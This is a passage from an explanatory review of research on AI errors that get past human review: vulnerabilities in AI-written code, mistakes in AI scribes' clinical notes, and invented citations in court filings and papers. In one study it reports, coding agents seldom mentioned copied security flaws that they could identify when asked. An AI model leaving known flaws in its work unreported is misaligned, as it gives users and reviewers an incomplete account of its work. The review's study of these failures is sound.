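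Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The rate was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers removed issues at a steady pace, fewer of the older ones should remain. Most removals may therefore happen early, and issues that last a few months may tend to stay, although the older commits may also differ in other ways. Developers fixed one code smell within hours and an undefined variable after 42 days. A web request without a time limit, which Devin added in December 2024, was still there when the researchers checked.

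The survival rate doesn't measure how often programmers miss an AI's mistakes. Programmers catch some mistakes before they commit the code, so those never enter the data. An issue that disappears after six weeks had already got past whoever accepted the code. Issues also disappear when someone deletes or rewrites a file without noticing the issues in it. The data also include commits from side branches, some of which may never have reached the main version.

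Two of the researchers checked 99 of the issues by hand. About 14% were false alarms from the static analysis. Their accuracy figures imply that about one in six of the issues marked as gone was still in the code, while 13% of those marked as surviving had gone. Applying these last two error rates to all the tracked issues would raise the survival rate from 22.7% to about 33%. The correction is rough because the sample was small and a much larger share of its issues had survived than in the full set.

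The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. People also introduce issues when they add new code, so this does not show that AI is worse than people at security.

### Working back from known vulnerabilities

Many static-analysis warnings never affect anyone. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* avoids this problem by starting from publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. It finds the commit that fixed each one, traces the faulty lines back to an earlier commit, and checks that commit for signatures from 40 AI tools. It then uses a language model to identify the vulnerability and assess whether the AI's commit caused it, because a commit can change the same file without being responsible.

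The latest available count, covering 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, lists 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them of high or critical severity. One was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can control through chat apps. The code was supposed to accept messages only from approved users, but it checked the sender's display name as well as their ID, so anyone could get past the check by changing their display name to match an approved ID. The check would have passed an ordinary test because approved users could still get in.

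The project had scanned 46,831 security advisories, but only 24% of them had a fix to trace. The 78 cases are therefore about 0.7% of the advisories that the method could examine. AI may also have caused some of the other 99.3%. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, made this point in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* when the count was 74, explaining that the team had not been able to detect AI involvement in the remaining cases.

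Zhao calls the count a lower bound, mainly because AI tools often leave no trace. Copilot's inline suggestions carry no signature, and some developers remove the signatures that other tools add. OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories and relied heavily on AI-written code, but the team could link only about 20 advisories to AI. The method also cannot cover closed-source software or vulnerabilities that nobody has disclosed and fixed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimated that the true number in open-source software was five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. The estimate is extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

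The count may also include some false attributions. Vibe Security Radar acknowledges that `git blame` can point to the wrong commit and that its language model may misjudge borderline cases. These errors probably matter much less than the missing signatures.

The number of new cases rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could mean that AI-written code became less secure, but there was also more of it, and more of it may have carried signatures. The count is also a poor basis for comparing tools. Claude Code appears most often, which Zhao attributes mostly to its always leaving a signature.

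In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) identified some AI mistakes without using signatures, by searching for commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for the problem they were fixing, such as "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot". They checked all 914 matches by hand, since a message like "fix bugs by Cursor" could mean that Cursor had either caused the bugs or found them. From these commits, developers' conversations with AI tools and 20 interviews, they identified 87 types of problem. The method is useful for learning what goes wrong but can't show how often, because developers rarely write down what they blame for a problem.

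### Code without a signature

A search for traces of AI tools in code can miss most of them if it checks only one place. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories. A search for Claude Code's own email address among commit authors found 28,154 commits. Searching commit messages for its signature as well raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. This total is a minimum, because some commits may carry neither trace.

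Some tools are almost invisible in commits. OpenAI's Codex had opened more than 814,000 pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project, but the researchers could find only 843 of its commits. When a project accepts a pull request, it often merges all the changes into one new commit, which erases the signature that identifies the tool.

The visible commits also contain a different mix of work from pull requests. Among Devin's changes that stated their type, bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. An error rate measured on signed commits may therefore not apply to AI-written code in general, or even to other code from the same tool.

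Signatures also can't separate the model's work from the person's, because each one covers a whole commit. If a programmer introduces a flaw while editing the AI's code before committing it, the flaw counts as the AI's. But if the programmer accepts a flawed inline suggestion and commits it under their own name, the flaw counts as human. Sandoval and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by logging every suggestion that students accepted, but Git keeps no such log.

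A classifier that recognises AI-written code from its style could fill these gaps if it were accurate enough. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one for *AI Code in the Wild* and applied it to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. They conclude that people act as "security gatekeepers" for code that AI produces quickly, and that AI-introduced defects last longer and spread to more files when review is shallow.

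The second conclusion is better treated as a plausible hypothesis about what lets AI errors survive than as direct evidence, because the paper reports no measurements of how thorough the reviews were or how long the defects lasted.

The classifier is also too inaccurate to support firm conclusions about where vulnerabilities come from. In a test with equal amounts of human and AI code, it was right 71.8% of the time. The published figures imply that it mislabelled about 29% of the human-written files as AI-written. At that rate, it would flag the same share of a project's files even if people had written all of them. In the real projects, it labelled 25% of Java files and 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written, and attributed fewer than 25% of the vulnerabilities to AI. The Java and vulnerability figures are both lower than would be expected from mislabelling alone.

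The error rate on current code could be higher or lower, because all the human code in the test dated from 2008 to 2010. Wang and colleagues chose those years to be sure that no AI had been involved. But the test therefore compared old human code with recent AI code, so it cannot show how often the classifier mistakes recent human code for AI's. This seems to happen often, since the paper puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

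### Comparing AI commits with human ones

These counts don't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes. Liu and colleagues decided against a comparison with human commits because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI code.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions with AI agents, used static analysis to count new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of committed code. The rate was 0.12 for commits people wrote alone, 0.15 for those people and agents wrote together, and 0.47 for "vibe-coded" commits, where people left the coding to the agent. The low rate for shared work could mean that human involvement removes most of the extra flaws. But the difference may also reflect what the code is for, since people may choose vibe coding for quick prototypes or for web applications, where this kind of analysis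 tends to flag more.

Khosravani and Mockus got more favourable results for AI when they compared agents' commits with human commits in the same projects. They counted how often developers reverted a commit, which means undoing it completely. They also looked at which commits came just before a human bug fix:

| Agent | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted | AI commits before human bug fixes, relative to chance |
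|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |

For the last column, the researchers took each bug fix by a person and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, by chance alone it would also have made about 30% of these previous commits. A ratio of 0.33 means it made only about 10% of them.

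All three of these ratios are well below 1, in data covering more than 60 million bug-fix commits. They should be above 1 if agents were adding many obvious bugs that people soon had to fix, so this is some evidence that AI commits don't generally cause more bugs than human ones.

However, the ratio could be low even if AI code were just as buggy. People and agents often make several commits in a row to the same file, so a human commit of any kind is likely to follow another human commit. A fairer benchmark would be how often AI commits come before human commits that do not fix bugs. The measure also leaves out bugs that an agent fixes itself. This could matter a lot, since 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing bugs in their messages, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects.

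The data also lacked between 15% and 46% of the more recent commits, so the previous commit on record was often not the actual previous commit. Khosravani and Mockus call this measure the weakest of their evidence on code quality. When they compared it with a standard method that traces individual lines, the two agreed in 99% of 357 cases on whether AI or a person was responsible. But the standard method attributed only 1.1% of those cases to AI, so a measure that always attributed them to a person would have agreed just as often.

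The revert rates are easier to interpret, but they count only mistakes that someone noticed and undid completely. Developers fix many bugs with a new commit instead. Claude Code's lower rate could mean that it made fewer serious mistakes, that people gave it safer tasks or that they checked its work less carefully. OpenHands had a higher revert rate than people, possibly because developers often used it in new, experimental projects.

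The results from *SWE-chat* and the revert rates may both be right. Because insecure code often works well, a tool could cause fewer visible failures than people do while adding more vulnerabilities.

A better comparison would require a project to randomly assign incoming tasks to be done with or without AI, then follow the code for a year or more. This would balance the types of task between the two groups and provide commits known to be written without AI.

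### Vulnerabilities that agents copy

AI tools sometimes copy flaws already in the code, as the assistant did in the experiment by Sandoval and colleagues. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They removed a piece of code from each of 20 places in real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions with the same instructions, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other.

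In one task, the missing code needed a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should use. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at a similar function in another file, then included the check if that function had one and omitted it otherwise.

Across five models, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they did not need to read. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new ones that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points compared with having none, and secure existing applications raised it by 4.4 points.

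The researchers chose the 20 places because each had a known vulnerability and similar code nearby. The results therefore show how strongly existing code can influence an agent, but not how often agents copy flaws in everyday work.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58% of the time next to insecure code and 9% of the time next to secure code. About 49 of every 58 failures next to insecure code would therefore not have happened if someone had fixed the older flaw first. A before-and-after comparison would attribute every copied flaw to the AI, but a developer who wants to prevent such errors also needs to know about the older flaw. The experiment did not include human programmers, who might also have copied the insecure code.

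The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When the researchers asked three of them whether their insecure code contained any bugs, these agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. But agents seldom mentioned the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its insecure solutions, and three of the five models never did. Asking an agent to review its own work might catch many copied flaws, although the researchers did not measure how often the agents reported bugs in secure code.

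Instructions also changed how much the agents copied. Telling them to follow the project's existing style, a common request, widened the gap between the secure and insecure versions to 39–55 points, depending on the model. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them to write secure code, narrowed it to 11–32 points. In the web applications, the warning made agents benefit less from secure neighbouring code, so it seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general.

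If agents keep copying flaws, one that survives in a project could lead to others. Liu and colleagues count each surviving issue once, which would then understate the harm from leaving it in place. Sun and colleagues tested only one round of coding, so it is not yet known how quickly flaws would spread over many rounds, or how many of the copies human reviewers would catch.

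## Tracing AI errors in clinical notes and messages

Some health record systems keep both the draft an AI scribe writes and the note the clinician signs, so researchers can compare the two word by word. Code is harder to trace this way because Git records who committed a line but seldom what an AI tool first suggested. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) recovered 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections from audit trails at the University of California, Irvine.

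Comparing an AI draft with the final version shows what the clinician changed but not which version was right. To judge that, researchers need to know what happened in the consultation, but the recording may no longer exist. *For the record* reports that scribe products differ in whether they keep audio, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of whether a note is accurate.

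### A complete trace from 2016

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) is the most complete trace, though it predates AI scribes. It follows 217 notes that physicians at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

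| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

This is the source of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% that *For the record* attributes to human review. The transcriptionists cut the number of errors by about 91%, and the physicians then cut the remainder by about half. The usual AI scribe workflow has no transcriptionist, so the physicians' result is the closer comparison. But the errors that reached the physicians were probably harder to spot, because the transcriptionists had already missed them.

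One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN" (as needed). The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it, so the signed note listed the opioid on a fixed schedule.

These older rates are a poor guide to current tools, because the 2016 software only transcribed a physician's dictation, whereas an AI scribe has to select what matters in a conversation and summarise it.

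### Errors in scribes' drafts

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, none of them with a real patient. No clinician reviewed or signed the 565 notes the scribes produced, so the study cannot show how many errors would survive review.

A language model searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. The researchers dropped those the model had rated unimportant. Two models from different companies then used the transcript to try to refute each of the remaining 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 177 notes (31.3%) with at least one verified failure. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

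Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which some clinics' systems would provide. Excluding invented identities and dates, the errors a record was most likely to prevent, lowers the rate to 24.8%.

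The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. The researchers re-reviewed a fifth of the notes with one of the models. It found errors in 27.8% of them when told to refute any finding it defensibly could, and in 96.5% when told to be more lenient about accepting findings. A clinic can't conclude much from comparing two vendors' error rates unless the same reviewers applied the same standard to both. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, but they have published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the count.

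Some scribe errors are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg" (plant care). But when a scribe invents an examination, the note reads like a record of a real one. Fox and colleagues expect clinicians to miss fluent errors like this more often, but they did not test this.

### Physicians' ratings of their own drafts

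A clinician who was at the visit can judge a draft note without a recording. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. In it, 31 physicians rated 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the day of the visit.

| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
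|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained invented information | 11.5% |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% |
| Showed possible bias | 1.1% |
| Any error that risked serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when that was not the plan.

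The 5.3% includes only errors the physicians noticed, and they presumably corrected most of these before signing. It excludes errors they overlooked, which are the most likely to remain in a signed note, so it is not a miss rate. The physicians were also filling in a form that asked about each type of error, so they may have read these drafts more carefully than usual.

### Unedited drafts and missed errors

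The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Many of the untouched notes may have been correct, since physicians found no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated. Taylor and colleagues don't report how many of the untouched notes contained an error.

The amount of editing also varies widely between clinicians. Cho and colleagues grouped 207 clinicians by how much they changed the medical and everyday terms in their drafts. Four left the terms unchanged, while 28 made changes large enough to suggest they were restructuring whole drafts. The four may have been careless, or their visits may have been simple ones that the scribe handled well. The study did not check the notes for errors, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

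### What clinicians change and why

Counting edits is no better a way to measure how many AI errors clinicians correct. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed 713 edits in 200 notes. 40% of the edits involved tests, procedures and orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medicines and 26% diagnoses, and an edit could involve more than one of these. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", giving a proper dose for an epilepsy drug taken twice a day. That looks like a correction, but many changes are harder to classify, and the researchers had no audio to check them against.

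For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 clinicians at the same health system why they edit the drafts. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. AI scribes had, for example, recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. But more mentioned adding detail their specialty needs (25), meeting billing and legal requirements (25), or making the note more professional and quicker to read (26).

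Clinicians can make the same edit for different reasons. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text, they introduced cautious wording more often than they removed it. Some of these edits correct the AI. One clinician interviewed by Guo and Hu's team complained that they had said "possibly" but the AI wrote the diagnosis as definite. Another described writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. Comparing the AI draft with the edited note would show only that the clinician had made the wording more cautious.

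Clinicians also add facts that the scribe could not have known, such as a test result they saw elsewhere. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 45% of the notes in a set of 30,000 contain at least one edit that the model's inputs do not support. Such edits may be accurate and fill a real gap in the draft, but even a better model could not have made them from the same inputs.

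The estimate is rough because it depends on one researcher's hand check of 20 notes. An AI tool flagged 57% of the notes, and the researcher agreed with the tool on 80% of the 20, which gives 57% × 80% = 45.6%. The true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to a half, or higher if the tool missed some cases. All the notes came from a product made by Abridge, where the researchers worked.

An edit can also leave the error in place, as often happened when physicians revised flawed replies in the simulated inbox. A researcher has to check the original and edited versions against the consultation to tell whether an edit corrected an error, failed to correct it, or introduced a new one.

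Comparisons of drafts with signed notes can also miss the worst drafts. At Irvine, clinicians choose which AI-written sections to insert, and *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) excluded pairs in which the final section was empty. If a clinician deleted a section because it was full of mistakes, the comparison would not count those mistakes as caught.

### Errors that start with an interpreter

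Even with a recording, researchers can misjudge where an error began, because the people recorded make mistakes too. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver and an English-speaking clinician. Medical students acted them out, and the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Of the two AI scribes tested, one carried 11 of these errors (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%).

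The scribes were much more likely to repeat the interpreter's errors about what patients and caregivers had said (8 and 10 out of 10) than about what clinicians had said (3 and 2 out of 10). In one case, a caregiver said that the patient's throat itched, the interpreter said it was burning, and both notes recorded a burning throat. The human interpreter introduced this error, but a provenance record that began with the AI's draft would wrongly attribute it to the model. A clinician who spoke no Spanish would have understood only the interpreter's version, and so could not correct the note from memory.

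Sometimes the AI did better than a clinician relying on an interpreter could have done alone. When the interpreter left out a patient's wheezing, one AI scribe picked it up from the original Spanish and included it in the note.

In other cases, the AI made the human error worse. A patient reported not hearing well and having ringing in one ear, but the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One AI scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as the interpreter's error passing into the note, but it is also a new false statement by the AI. If they had excluded unsupported denials like this one, the rates would have been 45% and 55%.

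An accurate note can also hide an interpreting error. A clinician recommended two Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so the researchers counted no error in either. Anyone reading the notes later would wrongly assume the patient had been told six hours.

### How often clinicians use drafted replies

Audit logs can show whether clinicians start from AI drafts when they reply to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4%, and changes to the prompts raised it from 12% to 20%.

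Low use limits how many errors can reach patients, but it doesn't show that clinicians rejected the drafts for being wrong. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives other possible reasons for the low use, such as a poor fit with clinicians' workflows and the effort of reviewing a constant stream of text.

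The rate also depends on how use is defined. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 replies by 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of replies, but kept more than 10% of its text in only 43% of those, or about 25% of all replies.

Neither figure shows whether the draft influenced what the clinician wrote. In one example, the draft confirmed that norovirus can remain in stool for up to three weeks. The clinician wrote a completely different reply, which told the patient that the virus was "indeed contagious for 3 weeks". If the three-week figure had been wrong, the error would have reached the patient with almost none of the AI's wording. But the draft began "It is correct that", so the patient had probably mentioned the three weeks first, and the AI may have contributed nothing to the clinician's answer.

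### Signed notes with and without AI

To find out whether AI scribes add errors to medical records, researchers would have to count errors in signed notes from similar visits with and without AI. That study still seems to be missing. The existing ones each lack at least one part of it:

| Study | What researchers could check the text against | Signed notes | Notes written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
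| Zhou and colleagues | Recordings | Yes | No |
| Fox and colleagues | Transcripts | No | No |
| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians' knowledge of the visit | Amount of editing only | No |
| *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Rabotin and colleagues | Scripts | No | No |

Fox and colleagues summarise other researchers' comparisons of AI notes with human ones. In a study by Palm and colleagues, who had ties to the AI scribe's vendor, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The physicians' rate seems high, possibly because physicians write down things they saw or already knew, which a reviewer working from a transcript could mistake for inventions. Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers write notes on the same five cases, and blinded raters scored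 the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. As Fox and colleagues describe them, neither study measured what errors would remain after a clinician had corrected the AI note.

Clinicians may often omit information even without AI. *For the record* cites a finding that nursing records lacked 50.5% of the patient problems and 20.8% of the interventions that nurses had discussed aloud. It also reports that, in direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to hallucinate. An AI scribe could therefore reduce errors overall while introducing some new ones, as the aid did in Skitka's flight experiment.

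A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues came close to providing the missing comparison. It assigned physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working, and covered more than 48,000 visits in the scribe groups. But the researchers surveyed physicians about errors instead of auditing the notes. An audit would have needed recordings from all three groups, and clinics have little reason to record visits without a scribe.

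## Documented cases in courts, publishing and research

Citations are much easier to check than clinical notes. Anyone can find out years later whether a cited court decision or journal article exists, but checking a clinical note can require a recording that the clinic has already deleted.

### Why invented citations stand out

Many of the best-known AI errors in finished work are citations of cases and papers that do not exist. These errors are easy to prove. Their origin is usually clear, because people often get a year or a page number wrong but rarely make up a whole case by accident. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that researchers seldom invent citations themselves, and its writers knew of no article or news story about anyone doing so.

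An invented citation is strong evidence of AI use, but not proof, because people sometimes invent citations on purpose. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* points out that paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, have produced fictitious texts since the 1960s, often with made-up references.

### How a court case enters the database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It listed 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case normally qualifies only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on false AI output. An opponent's allegation is not enough,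 but he includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

An error enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. The database covers the United States best because US court records are easier to get.

In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton analysed 342 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and found that 91% involved invented cases or citations. Their share of all AI errors in court filings could be much lower, because courts may expose invented citations more often than other errors. Suppose the AI errors in filings consist of 1,000 invented citations and 10,000 failures to mention an important case. If courts expose 20% of the invented citations and 0.1% of the omissions, 200 invented citations and 10 omissions will become public. Invented citations would then make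 up 95% of the known errors but only 9% of all errors.

Burton also found that in most of the cases the court had only implied that AI was involved. Judges may infer this from the fake citation itself. The inference is reasonable, but it means the database can't show how often people invent citations without AI.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. But the counts for recent quarters may still grow as more decisions are found. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin therefore probably found most of the other 254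 later.

Even a complete list of known cases would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed. The number of AI-assisted filings is probably rising. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 US federal complaints in which a detector estimated that the AI-generated share rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. If so, known errors per AI-assisted filing may have fallen faster than the case counts. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That may be true of invented citations, but the database provides little information about errors that are harder to spot.

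### Filings that got past several people

In January 2026, a law firm in Wilmington, Delaware, filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed the brief had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense the arguments. A junior attorney and a paralegal checked the citations, and the signer filed the brief without personally verifying them.

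Five days later, the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, made-up quotations and false statements of law. The signer filed a corrected version the next day. According to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements themselves. For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries that appears nowhere in the decision. *Perconti* is a real case, so checking only that it existed would not have revealed the error.

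Brinsa reports that the signing lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, that the firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and that more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The court ordered the signing lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm. The lawyer's clients still won the fee dispute.

According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware federal court discovered AI-generated legal authorities in a 2025 brief and found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional conduct rules. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer based where the court sits who works with a legal team from elsewhere. This lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for the errors. Involving another lawyer adds little protection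 if that lawyer has no time to read the brief.

In Kansas, a judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 for signing documents with fake citations and quotations in a patent case (Mealey's, *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors*, 2026). Specialist legal software can also produce fake citations. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania motion with eight fake citations from what the ruling called one of the "most premier" legal research tools.

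These cases show that an error can get past several reviewers, but they don't show that extra reviewers are useless, because the database includes only filings with errors that no one caught before they reached the court. Even if a second reviewer caught nine out of ten errors, the public record would include only the ones that were missed.

The accounts of how errors happened also come from people with a reason to protect themselves. The Delaware signer first blamed an oversight by the paralegal. Brinsa also describes a US government lawyer who told a court that false quotations came from a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that an AI tool had produced them. Justice Department investigators later found that the lawyer had made false and misleading statements to the court.

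Some people may pick up AI errors without setting out to use AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

### Reports, news stories and a book

In court, opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Readers of a consultancy report usually have less reason to check its references, so outsiders may find the errors only after publication. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, reports that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, found AI hallucinations in a KPMG report about AI. GPTZero benefits commercially from finding such errors, but others can easily check whether a reference exists.

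Quotations are harder to check than citations. No database lists everything a person has said, so an editor may have to find the original interview or contact the speaker. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth* (2026), a book about how AI reshapes reality. It also mentions Benj Edwards, an AI reporter who lost their job over AI-invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent. It is less certain that AI produced a misattributed quotation than an invented court case, since people often credit the wrong person on their own.

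An invented speaker is easier to expose. Within two months, a site called News-USA Today quoted five supposed experts from the digital-rights group EFF, and Techdirt published EFF's response that none of them exists. But it is unclear whether anyone reviewed the articles before publication. If nobody did, these are AI errors in published work but not evidence of how well people catch mistakes.

### Counting invented references in research papers

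Research papers are a better source of rates than court decisions, because researchers can search millions of them without waiting for someone to complain. Two large audits in 2026 did this in different ways:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from three preprint servers and PubMed Central | 2.5 million from PubMed Central |
| References checked | 111 million | 97 million |
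| What they counted | Rise in untraceable references above the level before AI chatbots | Individual references that appeared in no database |
| Result | 146,932 invented references in 2025 | 4,046 from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 |

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the title of each reference in academic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works are missing from these sources, so the researchers did not assume that every untraceable reference was fake. The share of untraceable references was stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they attribute the rise to AI. Their total for 2025 assumes that trends up to August continued for the rest of the year.

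In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each paper it lists. When a reference's title did not match the paper with that number, they searched four databases for the title. Independent reviewers found the system's classifications 91% precise. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. The figure rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

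The two audits produced very different estimates for biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues' figures for PubMed Central imply about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers in August 2025, while Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of that year. The lower figure is probably too low, because an invented paper may have no PubMed identifier and Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fakes their method missed. The higher figure could be too high if real references also became harder to trace, for example because databases took time to add new papers. Both audits found a steep rise, but the actual rate remains uncertain.

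Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many invented references get past later checks. About 79% passed moderation at arXiv, a preprint server whose moderators don't systematically check reference lists. Of the invented references in preprints on another server, bioRxiv, 85% remained in the published journal version. These figures resemble miss rates for moderators, editors and peer reviewers. They don't show how often authors miss invented references, because they cover only those the authors had already missed, and nobody knows how many others the authors removed before submitting.

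Checking references may also become harder over time. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Someone who finds such an entry may take it as proof that the work exists.

### Errors that no database can reveal

Even a perfect search for fake citations would leave most other kinds of error in place. The effort needed to check a legal brief depends on what is wrong with it:

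| Error | What a reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Search for it in a legal database |
| A made-up quotation from a real case | Open the decision and look for the words |
| A false description of a real case | Read the decision |
| A relevant case that the brief leaves out | Repeat the research |

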